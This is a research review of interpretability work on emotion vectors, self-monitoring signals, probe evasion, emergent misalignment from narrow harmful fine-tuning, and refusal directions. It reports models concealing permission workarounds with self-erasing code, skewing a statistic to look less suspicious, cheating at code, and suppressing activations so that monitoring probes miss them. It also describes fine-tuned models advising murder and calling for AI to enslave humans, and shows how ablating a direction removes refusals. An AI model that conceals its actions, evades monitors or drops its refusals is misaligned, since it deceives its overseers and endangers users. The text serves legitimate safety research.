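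A model can behave consistently without a persistent internal state. In another pair of prompts, a user says that their marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, activation of the "happy" vector still differed between the two prompts during the description, and especially just before the reply. The model can retrieve the earlier sentence through attention when it becomes relevant, and persona drift seems to persist in the same way. The comparison with neuromodulators fails most clearly here because, as Sofroniew and colleagues note, brains maintain a state through continuing activity and neuromodulation, while a transformer retrieves relevant information from earlier tokens.

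Training can set a more lasting emotional tone by changing the weights. Just before replying, the post-trained model had higher projections on "brooding" and "gloomy" than its base model, and lower projections on "playful" and "exuberant". The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally challenging prompts, so post-training shifted the emotional profile in much the same way regardless of topic. This shift is closer to a general setting than anything the researchers found within a conversation.

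### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may represent situations rather than emotions, since a desperate character in a story usually has few options and little time. On this reading, the model represents such things as how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching and whether its actions are reversible, and emotion vectors capture part of this because people describe situations in emotional language. Adding the "desperate" vector would then work by making the model continue as an agent that is running out of options.

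Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely in that model, and vectors for unpleasant emotions made them less likely. A vector for perfectionism, a character trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both vectors put the model in a careful, risk-aware context, and this is a good reason to doubt that the emotional content of the vectors causes the change in behaviour.

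Peiris's other examples are less convincing. In one, activity on the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof, but a person can also be satisfied with a wrong proof, especially after a long struggle. Peiris also notes that adding the "desperate" vector made Sonnet 4.5 cheat at programming without sounding desperate. People can also act on an emotion without voicing it, and in the blackmail test the steered model did write frantically. Peiris later gets the programming result backwards, citing it as a case where steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour.

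Peiris proposes applying both emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features to the same episodes to decide between the two readings. Anthropic used the features to study two cases of concealment but did not report emotion vectors for them. In one, the model used self-erasing code to hide a way around its permissions, and in the other it widened a confidence interval to look less suspicious. If the concealment features were strongly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, a monitor that relied on emotion vectors would miss such behaviour. For the reward-hacking episodes, where Anthropic reported only emotion vectors, the features could show whether the model represents the hack before the "desperate" vector rises.

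These checks would show how much an emotion-based monitor misses, but they might not settle what the vectors represent. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that many other representations contribute to blackmail and cheating, so it would fit their account if emotion-vector activity did not change during concealment. A more direct test of what the vectors represent would vary emotion and situation separately, for instance with stories about calm people who are running out of options. The measured effects of steering hold whichever interpretation is right.

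### Functional metacognition

Li and colleagues studied signals about a model's own circumstances, which they call functional metacognition. They defined six dimensions and wrote 200 pairs of prompts for each, where both prompts in a pair ask the same question but frame it differently. They trained a probe in every layer to tell which framing the model had received, using the activation at the last prompt token. The table gives the probe accuracy in the best layer. Guessing would give 0.50. The Qwen3 models have 0.6, 14, 30 and 235 billion parameters.

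| Dimension | Framings compared | 0.6B | 14B | 30B | 235B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | scored answer / casual question from a friend | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Self-assessed capability | expert mathematician / small, error-prone model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Perceived risk | safety-critical / practice only | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
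| Computational effort | answer at once / show all reasoning | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Audience expertise | PhD researcher / five-year-old | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Intentionality | precise and factual / open and creative | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The framings are clearly easier to tell apart in larger Qwen models, but a probe can do well here just by detecting which sentence the prompt contained. In the 30B model, the probe for effort scored 1.00 on the output of the first layer, which is early for the model to have computed anything about itself. Li and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by applying the probes to questions from a separate test of factual knowledge, where accuracy averaged 0.81 in the Qwen models and 0.54 in Llama. But they used the same framing templates, so the result shows that the probes work with different questions, not that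 they would detect the same state from different wording.

The six probe directions were nearly at right angles. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the dimensions are independent, but it is weak evidence because random directions are usually nearly at right angles too. The differences in mean activation were much more alike, with a single component accounting for 68% to 97% of their variance.

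The researchers tested steering by adding a probe direction, subtracting it, or leaving the model unchanged while it solved school mathematics problems. In the 30B model, steering with the effort direction shortened answers by 28% and raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. In the 14B model, steering with the capability direction raised accuracy from 25% to 44%. The 25% starting score is surprisingly low, since Li and colleagues note that recent models get close to full marks on this test. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing a problem with how the model answered rather than from better reasoning.

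For other directions, accurate decoding did not predict what steering would do. Audience expertise was almost perfectly decodable in the larger models, but steering with it alone hardly changed the replies. Adding the evaluation-awareness direction made the 14B and 30B models more informal, although people usually become more formal when tested. Li and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch between the direction and their behavioural score.

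Li and colleagues also added all six directions at once while the models answered 16 questions. Five of the six behavioural scores moved as predicted in the 30B model, and four did in the 235B model. If each score were equally likely to go up or down, at least five of six would move as predicted about 11% of the time. The results therefore only suggest that the directions can be controlled independently, and an LLM judge's biases may have affected the scores. The effort direction is the best candidate for a signal that changes how a model works, though its separate effect was tested on only one kind of task.

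### Contents that a model can report

The signals so far can act without appearing in the model's text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, set out to find the opposite, the contents that a Claude model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Here the input is the activation h at one token in some layer, and the output is the final layer's activation at that token or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives:

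J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves a general tendency to produce each token. Every token gets its own direction in each layer. The "J-space" is the set of activations that can be formed by adding a small number of these directions, typically up to 25.

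One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Only 6% to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's vector lies in the J-space, but that part has most of the effect on whether the model reports the concept. When the model was prompted to name something it was thinking of, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among its five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector.

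Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, in which the brain's specialised processors broadcast information through a common workspace, making it available for report and deliberate reasoning. In the model, feed-forward blocks amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Zeroing the 1% of attention heads that best relay these directions cut reports of an injected concept from 54% to 9%.

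Routine processing can bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model said French when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A mode such as output language can therefore continue even when the reportable representation of it is wrong.

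Emotion concepts don't clearly belong to either side, since words such as "panic" can appear in the lens when the model's text shows no emotion. Steering separately with the J-space part of the "desperate" vector and with the rest of it would help show whether the vector's effect on cheating depends on reportable content.

Dehaene and Naccache welcome the parallel with the brain but identify several differences. Their version of the theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the model's other computations. The J-space is localised in that only a few of its directions are active at once, mostly in the middle layers, but it has no separate location within a layer. Brain activity can also sustain itself without new input, while a transformer computes only when it processes tokens.

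Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the J-space's capacity of about 25 active directions, since human working memory holds only three or four items. Later tests by Gurnee and colleagues narrowed this gap. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at any time across the layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache had also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending two country names into one ambiguous input. The early layers reflected the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other.

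Some J-space contents look like self-monitoring. When Sonnet 4.5 played another character or had drifted from its own, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the lens at the start of its turn. They did not appear when it spoke as Claude, or in the base model. Such signals do not necessarily change behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues started some of the model's answers with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, but the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

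### Can models control their own activations?

Models can also change some of their internal signals when told to. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) told 25 open models to copy a neutral sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a concept such as bread. They measured the projection of each copied token's activation onto a direction for that concept.

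A single score from 0 to 1 combined six measures of control: raising the signal, suppressing it, setting it to one of four intensities, placing it in part of the sentence, sustaining it on every type of word, and confining it to one layer. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and did not follow model size. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, while two much newer GPT-OSS models scored near the bottom. Every model could raise the signal, and nearly all could vary its intensity, but none could confine it to a chosen layer. In two Olmo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.4 after post-training, although neither model had been trained to control the signal.

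Unlike a neuromodulator or the "desperate" vector, a signal that a model raises in this way can stay in the background without affecting its work. When told to think about an unrelated concept while factoring polynomials, Gemma 3 27B was about as accurate as it was without the instruction, with no distinguishable difference at any level of difficulty. The concept's signal stayed elevated on all but perhaps the hardest problems.

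Suppression could matter more for safety, because developers use probes to monitor models. Kowalski and colleagues found that, in seven of nine models, probes with a 1% false-alarm rate caught nearly every case of the model thinking about the concept. Detection fell to between 5% and 21% when models were told not to think about it. They describe this as evading the monitors, but if a model is told not to think about bread and doesn't, a probe that doesn't detect bread is working correctly. To show evasion, researchers would need to find a model using a concept in its reasoning while keeping the signal too low for the probe to detect.

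## Does narrow harmful training switch on one shared misaligned mode?

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing code with security holes. Researchers disagree about whether the training selects a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining, or teaches a harmful way of answering that carries over mainly to prompts resembling the training data.

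### From insecure code to bad advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. On eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

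Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code had no comparable effect, and neither did training the model to comply with harmful requests. In the third control, the model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. This didn't cause broad misalignment either. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have.

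Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) built three datasets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. In one example, the advice to a kayaker heading for rapids is that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. According to Betley and colleagues, training on these datasets produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It also appears in models with only pretraining, so the undoing of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

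### The toxic persona feature

The best-known evidence for a shared mode comes from GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and on insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare its middle-layer activations before and after training. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour, then steered with each of the top 1,000. Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. Adding them made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models better behaved.

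Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test at that level. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

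These features suggest a mechanism. A model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on wrong answers rewards any change that makes wrong answers more likely, and strengthening a malicious character does that. The character's other habits then show up on unrelated prompts.

When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues think the training may draw on a representation the model already has.

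Directions found without a sparse autoencoder also support the idea of a shared misaligned mode. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) used differences of mean activations to extract a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 across models trained on different datasets. Soligo and colleagues concluded that different kinds of harmful training converge on the same representation.

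### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes this explanation part of a general account of AI assistants. It compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, one of whom is the assistant. In the formal version, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, raising the weight of personas that would have given that answer and lowering the weight of those that wouldn't.

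With only two candidate characters, the updating would work like this for each training example:

new odds of malicious = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | competent)

Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than competent start at 1 to 99, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to put a security hole in a user's code. After three such examples, the odds are 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. If the user had asked for the security hole, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the odds would stay at about 1 to 99. The numbers are invented and fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows why the third control experiment is good evidence for the account. Inoculation prompting, in which developers train with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, relies on the same reasoning.

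The account also applies to changes unrelated to malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses the old names is more likely to be living in that century, so the training leads the model to give more weight to such characters.

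Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely personas explain an assistant's behaviour. They also point out that the evidence from inside models may be biased, because representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those formed in post-training. If so, researchers will find familiar characters disproportionately often.

### Tracing the characters to web text

If the characters come from pretraining, some pretraining text should correspond to them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for this text using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared feature activity in a model fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security answers with activity in one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, which cancels out changes due to the subject.

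They then selected 126 features, mostly for their apparent meaning, and steered with them. With incoherent answers limited to 10%, 25 of these features made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to bring out an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Adding it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

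Vetter and colleagues next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the successful features. Descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces ranked near the top. The models' training data isn't public, so the ranking shows what kind of text activates the features, but not where the models learned them.

Fine-tuning on these human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. It didn't cause clear misalignment even after another model had cleaned up the documents and added matching user prompts. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new requests and replies based on the documents. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time after fine-tuning on these pairs, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. The villainous content therefore increased misalignment, but only when it was rewritten as new requests and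 replies.

Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether that form was the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text. An earlier result suggests that machine-written text isn't essential. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. This caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted answers caused more of it than the highest-voted ones. Because even the highest-voted answers caused some, part of the misalignment may be due to a general weakening of the models' earlier training.

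The steering results show that persona features can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works through them. The features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning were not the most effective for steering. Subtracting a feature from a fine-tuned model is a more direct test. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting one feature cut misalignment from 17–28% to about 1% in all three fields. However, subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not remove it across all three fields.

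There also seems to be more than one harmful character. On the same prompt, the strongest feature in Gemma 2 produced megalomaniac declarations, the second strict pronouncements on gender roles, and the third calls for mass mobilisation. Wang and colleagues found similar variety in GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice were more likely to give harmful advice. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature quite reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

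### Harm falls with distance from the training data

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, with prompts affected according to how close they are to the training data inside the network. They tested this on 822 real user prompts from Chatbot Arena, choosing ones that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they recorded a middle-layer activation at the last token of each test prompt and each training prompt. For a test prompt with activation a, and with c as the average over the training prompts, they calculated:

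distance = 1 − cosine similarity of a and c

For example, if c = (3, 4), a prompt at (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a distance of 0.04, while one at (4, −3) is at right angles to c and has a distance of 1.

GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers to each test prompt for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and averaged each group's scores. The Spearman correlation, ρ, compares the groups' ranking by distance with their ranking by score, and would be −1 if every more distant group scored lower. It averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the same models before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the pattern doesn't arise just because some prompts invite harmful answers.

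Distance predicts harm less well for a single prompt than the figure suggests, because averaging over groups of 20 prompts removes most of the variation between them. The Pearson correlation between distance and harm was −0.72 for the group averages. If harm falls linearly with distance and everything else is independent noise, the correlation across individual prompts would be only about −0.22, and distance would explain about 5% of the variance in harm. Li and colleagues also used the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern held across many layers.

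Some of the noise comes from the scoring. Each prompt got one answer, and the judge's scores correlated at only 0.60 with human scores on a sample of 200 answers. Random scoring errors would hide a relationship rather than create one. The judge's errors would be more worrying if they were different on prompts close to the training data.

Distance may also partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is. The medical, financial and sports datasets consist of requests for advice, and open-ended prompts tend to lie closer to them than prompts such as translation tasks, which leave little room for a harmful answer. This could explain some of the correlation in the eight combinations that used these datasets. It is less likely to explain the correlation in the four that used insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

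Zhang and colleagues support the general idea with less noisy scores. They collected at least 50 answers to each question from fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Activations recorded before the harmful training predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores between questions. The more a test prompt's activation overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly the two changed during training. However, different training datasets affected different questions, so the original model's representation of a prompt doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

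Distance works much less well for small changes in wording. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight questions used by Betley and colleagues, which left the meaning largely unchanged but could greatly alter how harmful the answers were. Across three fine-tuned models, the correlation between distance and harm was only −0.06 to −0.12. They then used regression to find the direction v in the original model's activations that best predicted harm on the Chatbot Arena prompts:

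predicted harm = ⟨a − c, v⟩

This time a and c were averages over response tokens. The predictions correlated with harm at 0.53 to 0.75 on the questions with random tokens and at 0.33 to 0.42 on paraphrases. The direction in which a prompt differs from the training data therefore matters, as well as the distance. The fitted direction is specific to one model and one dataset, so this result doesn't support a shared misalignment direction.

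### Do different datasets produce the same direction?

Soligo and colleagues had found that the misalignment directions of models trained on the three advice datasets were highly similar. Li and colleagues next examined this shared direction using datasets in other formats as well. One contains unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it causes emergent misalignment even though the content is harmless. Li and colleagues also rewrote the medical advice and the tastes as programming tasks, keeping the content the same. The table gives the average cosine similarity across layers between the misalignment directions of models trained on each pair of datasets.

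| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice | financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice | insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice | insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice | unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice | medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice | unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

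Directions are similar when the training data share a conversational format, even if one dataset contains dangerous medical advice and the other bad taste in music. They are much less similar when one dataset is conversation and the other is code, even if both have the same medical content. Soligo and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.8, close to the 0.77 that Li and colleagues found for medical and financial advice. The two sides disagree about whether this similarity extends to other formats. Wang and colleagues had also found that insecure code activated the most distinctive set of features in GPT-4o.

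Format also affects how much misalignment appears. Li and colleagues found that, averaged over models and datasets, the code version of a dataset caused about half as much misalignment as the conversational version. The standard test questions are conversational, so conversational training data are closer to the test. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they made the test more like the training data. Their model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when a question asked for the reply in the form of code.

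Two kinds of training can produce directions with a low cosine similarity even if they produce the same character. A difference of means captures everything that separates the two sets of responses it is computed from, and a model trained on code may include code in its misaligned responses. Its direction would then strongly reflect writing code, along with any malice. Comparing insecure code with medical advice rewritten as code would help test this explanation. If format is the main cause of the low similarities, those two directions should be close.

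Li and colleagues also tested the directions by ablating them. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, whereas removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If both kinds of training had produced the same direction, removing either version should have reduced misalignment.

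This is strong evidence against a direction that works for every dataset, but the increase is hard to interpret. The two directions are almost at right angles, so removing one should barely affect the other. The insecure-code direction may overlap with something that was restraining the medical model, or the ablation may have damaged the model more generally. Li and colleagues report no ablation of a random direction, which could have distinguished these explanations. The result also comes from one model and one training dataset, and the starting rate was below 5%, so low that a change in a few answers to one of the eight questions can noticeably alter the total.

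### Does the distance pattern rule out a persona?

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting a general evil persona. They told four models to be evil in a system prompt, and separately showed them eight examples of evil answers. Both methods made the models misbehave, but distance from the insecure-code training data no longer had a consistent effect on how much they misbehaved. With the evil system prompt, the correlations between distance and misbehaviour were −0.08, −0.28, −0.66 and +0.69, compared with −0.64 to −0.86 after fine-tuning.

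The comparison shows that the distance pattern depends on training. It is weaker evidence about personas, because the prompted models had never seen the insecure code, so there is no reason to expect their behaviour to depend on distance from it. For the models that saw eight examples, the relevant distance would be from those examples. Olmo's correlation was almost the same under the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), so the contrast doesn't hold in every model.

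In *The Persona Selection Model*, the assistant's character can vary with context, because the earlier conversation and the current prompt still affect which character is most probable. A prompt that resembles the harmful training data could therefore bring out the malicious character more strongly than a distant one. That would explain both the distance pattern and conditional misalignment, in which a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training context. The measurements count against a switch that makes responses to every prompt equally harmful, but Marks and colleagues make a weaker claim than that.

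If any pattern of misbehaviour can be put down to context, the persona explanation is hard to prove wrong. It would be more useful if it could predict which prompts bring the character out. The distance account already does this to some extent, but it doesn't explain why the same training is harmless when the training prompts ask for insecure code, unless the request moves those prompts far from ordinary questions.

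### What a misalignment rate leaves out

Much of the evidence on both sides relies on a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, instead measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight open models fine-tuned on each of 13 datasets. To compare behaviours that were not equally common at the start, they expressed each increase as a share of the largest possible one:

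shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a behaviour rises from 20% to 60% of answers, for example, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Domingues and colleagues then compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The standard rate predicted the overall amount of misbehaviour well, but predicted its kind much less well. This is hard to reconcile with one misaligned mode that looks the same everywhere, although some of the differences are between base models rather than training datasets.

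The standard questions can also miss the effect completely. Across the eight models, training on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 on these questions but shifted discrimination by an average of 0.18.

Newer models may be less affected. The average shift was between 0.20 and 0.57 in six of the models but only 0.08 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, the two most recent. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the Qwen result may be due to their use of LoRA, which trains small added matrices rather than all the weights. In 48 of this model's 64 layers, LoRA left the part that passes information between tokens unchanged. Gemma 4's low average doesn't mean the training was harmless, because its shift in deception was still 0.43.

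Superficial features of the data can mislead as well. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. When the experimenters matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues had realigned GPT-4o with just 120 examples of secure code, so it would be worth checking whether length played a part there too.

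### An experiment to separate the explanations

Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models, data and training methods, which makes the results hard to compare. For instance, Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce written answers, so it isn't known whether the distance pattern also appears after the kind of reinforcement learning Wang and colleagues used.

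A better test would vary the character implied by the training answers while keeping the prompts the same. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of a model on identical medical questions. In the first dataset the adviser wants to hurt patients, in the second the adviser means well but relies on outdated medicine, and in the third the adviser is careless about every risk. The answers would have the same length and format and give equally dangerous advice. Because the training prompts are identical, any test prompt would be equally far from them in all three datasets.

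The test prompts would range from medical questions to programming tasks and be equally open-ended at each distance from the training data. They should also present situations in which the three characters would act differently, such as being offered power over other people or having a chance to hide a mistake. If training selects a persona, the first model should seek power and hide its mistakes even in programming tasks, while the second should admit a mistake once someone points it out. If training mainly affects prompts close to the training data, the three models should differ less as the prompts get further from it, and on programming tasks all three should behave much as they did before training.

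Both explanations could be true, with the persona weakening as prompts become less like the training data. Researchers could test this by measuring persona features on every test prompt and steering to hold them at the same level on near and distant prompts. If misalignment then no longer fell with distance, distance would matter because it affects how strongly the persona is active. If misalignment still fell, those features could not be the cause of the decline, and there would be a much stronger case that emergent misalignment depends on proximity to the training data.

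## Is a mode carried by one direction or by several?

The dispute over whether harmful training produces one misalignment direction resembles an earlier dispute about refusal, the mode in which a chat model declines a request. Researchers first concluded that a single direction carried refusal, and later work has narrowed that conclusion without overturning it.

### From a single refusal direction to a cone

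Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless requests. In the chat models they tested, removing this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether other directions could do the same. They searched by optimisation for directions with two properties: adding more of the direction makes refusal more likely, and removing it stops refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. Such a region is a cone:

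r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, which includes (0.6, 0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But as they added dimensions, more of the directions in the cone had little effect, especially in smaller models.

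Directions at right angles can still share mechanisms. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if later layers respond only to the first number, both have the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues found a similar dependence between the difference-of-means direction and a refusal direction at right angles to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence, under which removing one direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this standard and barely affected each other. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a steadily larger effect, which suggests that they are not just different views of one mechanism. But they were all optimised towards the same target replies,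 which had been generated using the difference-of-means direction. This may have favoured directions that feed into the same later process.

### Why removing one direction can leave the behaviour intact

Two directions can each be enough to cause refusal without either being necessary. Suppose that a model refuses if either of two numbers in an activation is above 1, and that a harmful request gives h = (3, 3). Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), and removing (0, 1) instead leaves (3, 0), so the model still refuses in both cases. Adding three times any unit vector in the cone between the two directions to a neutral activation of (0, 0) causes refusal, because at least one number is then above 2.

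A difference of means can make a mode look as if one direction carries it when several do. If harmful requests average (3, 3) and harmless requests average (0, 0), the difference is (3, 3), and dividing by its length gives about (0.71, 0.71). Removing this direction from an activation of (3, 3) leaves (0, 0) and the model answers, so a single direction seems to carry the mode. But another request may raise only the first number, giving (3, 0). Removing the same direction then leaves (1.5, −1.5), and the model still refuses.

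In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

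Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless made the model refuse. On a test set where Gemma had refused half of the prompts before steering, it now refused at least 92% of those it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering and found that the directions gave much the same trade-off between the two rates.

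Removing directions gave less uniform results. On a mixed set of prompts, removing a direction calculated from a single kind of refusal eliminated at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, while removing one calculated from all 11 kinds eliminated 81.1%. The figures were 39.1% and 69.5% for Llama 3 8B, and 73.5% and 87.1% for Qwen 7B. A single direction can therefore account for most refusals in these models if researchers calculate it from a wide enough range of cases.

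The exact sizes of these effects are less certain, because two of Joad and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile. They report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% for several other kinds. In their mixed test, however, the general safety direction eliminated only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals.

### Why different vectors can have the same effect

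Two steering vectors can also work equally well because later layers ignore whatever distinguishes them. If a third number in the activation has no influence on the output, adding (3, 0, 4) has the same effect as adding (3, 0, 0), although their cosine similarity is only 0.6. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this generally. For weak steering, with J as the Jacobian from activations to output scores:

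change in output ≈ αJv

If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Infinitely many vectors therefore have that effect, and observing the output can't show which one the model itself uses. This argument is limited because J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

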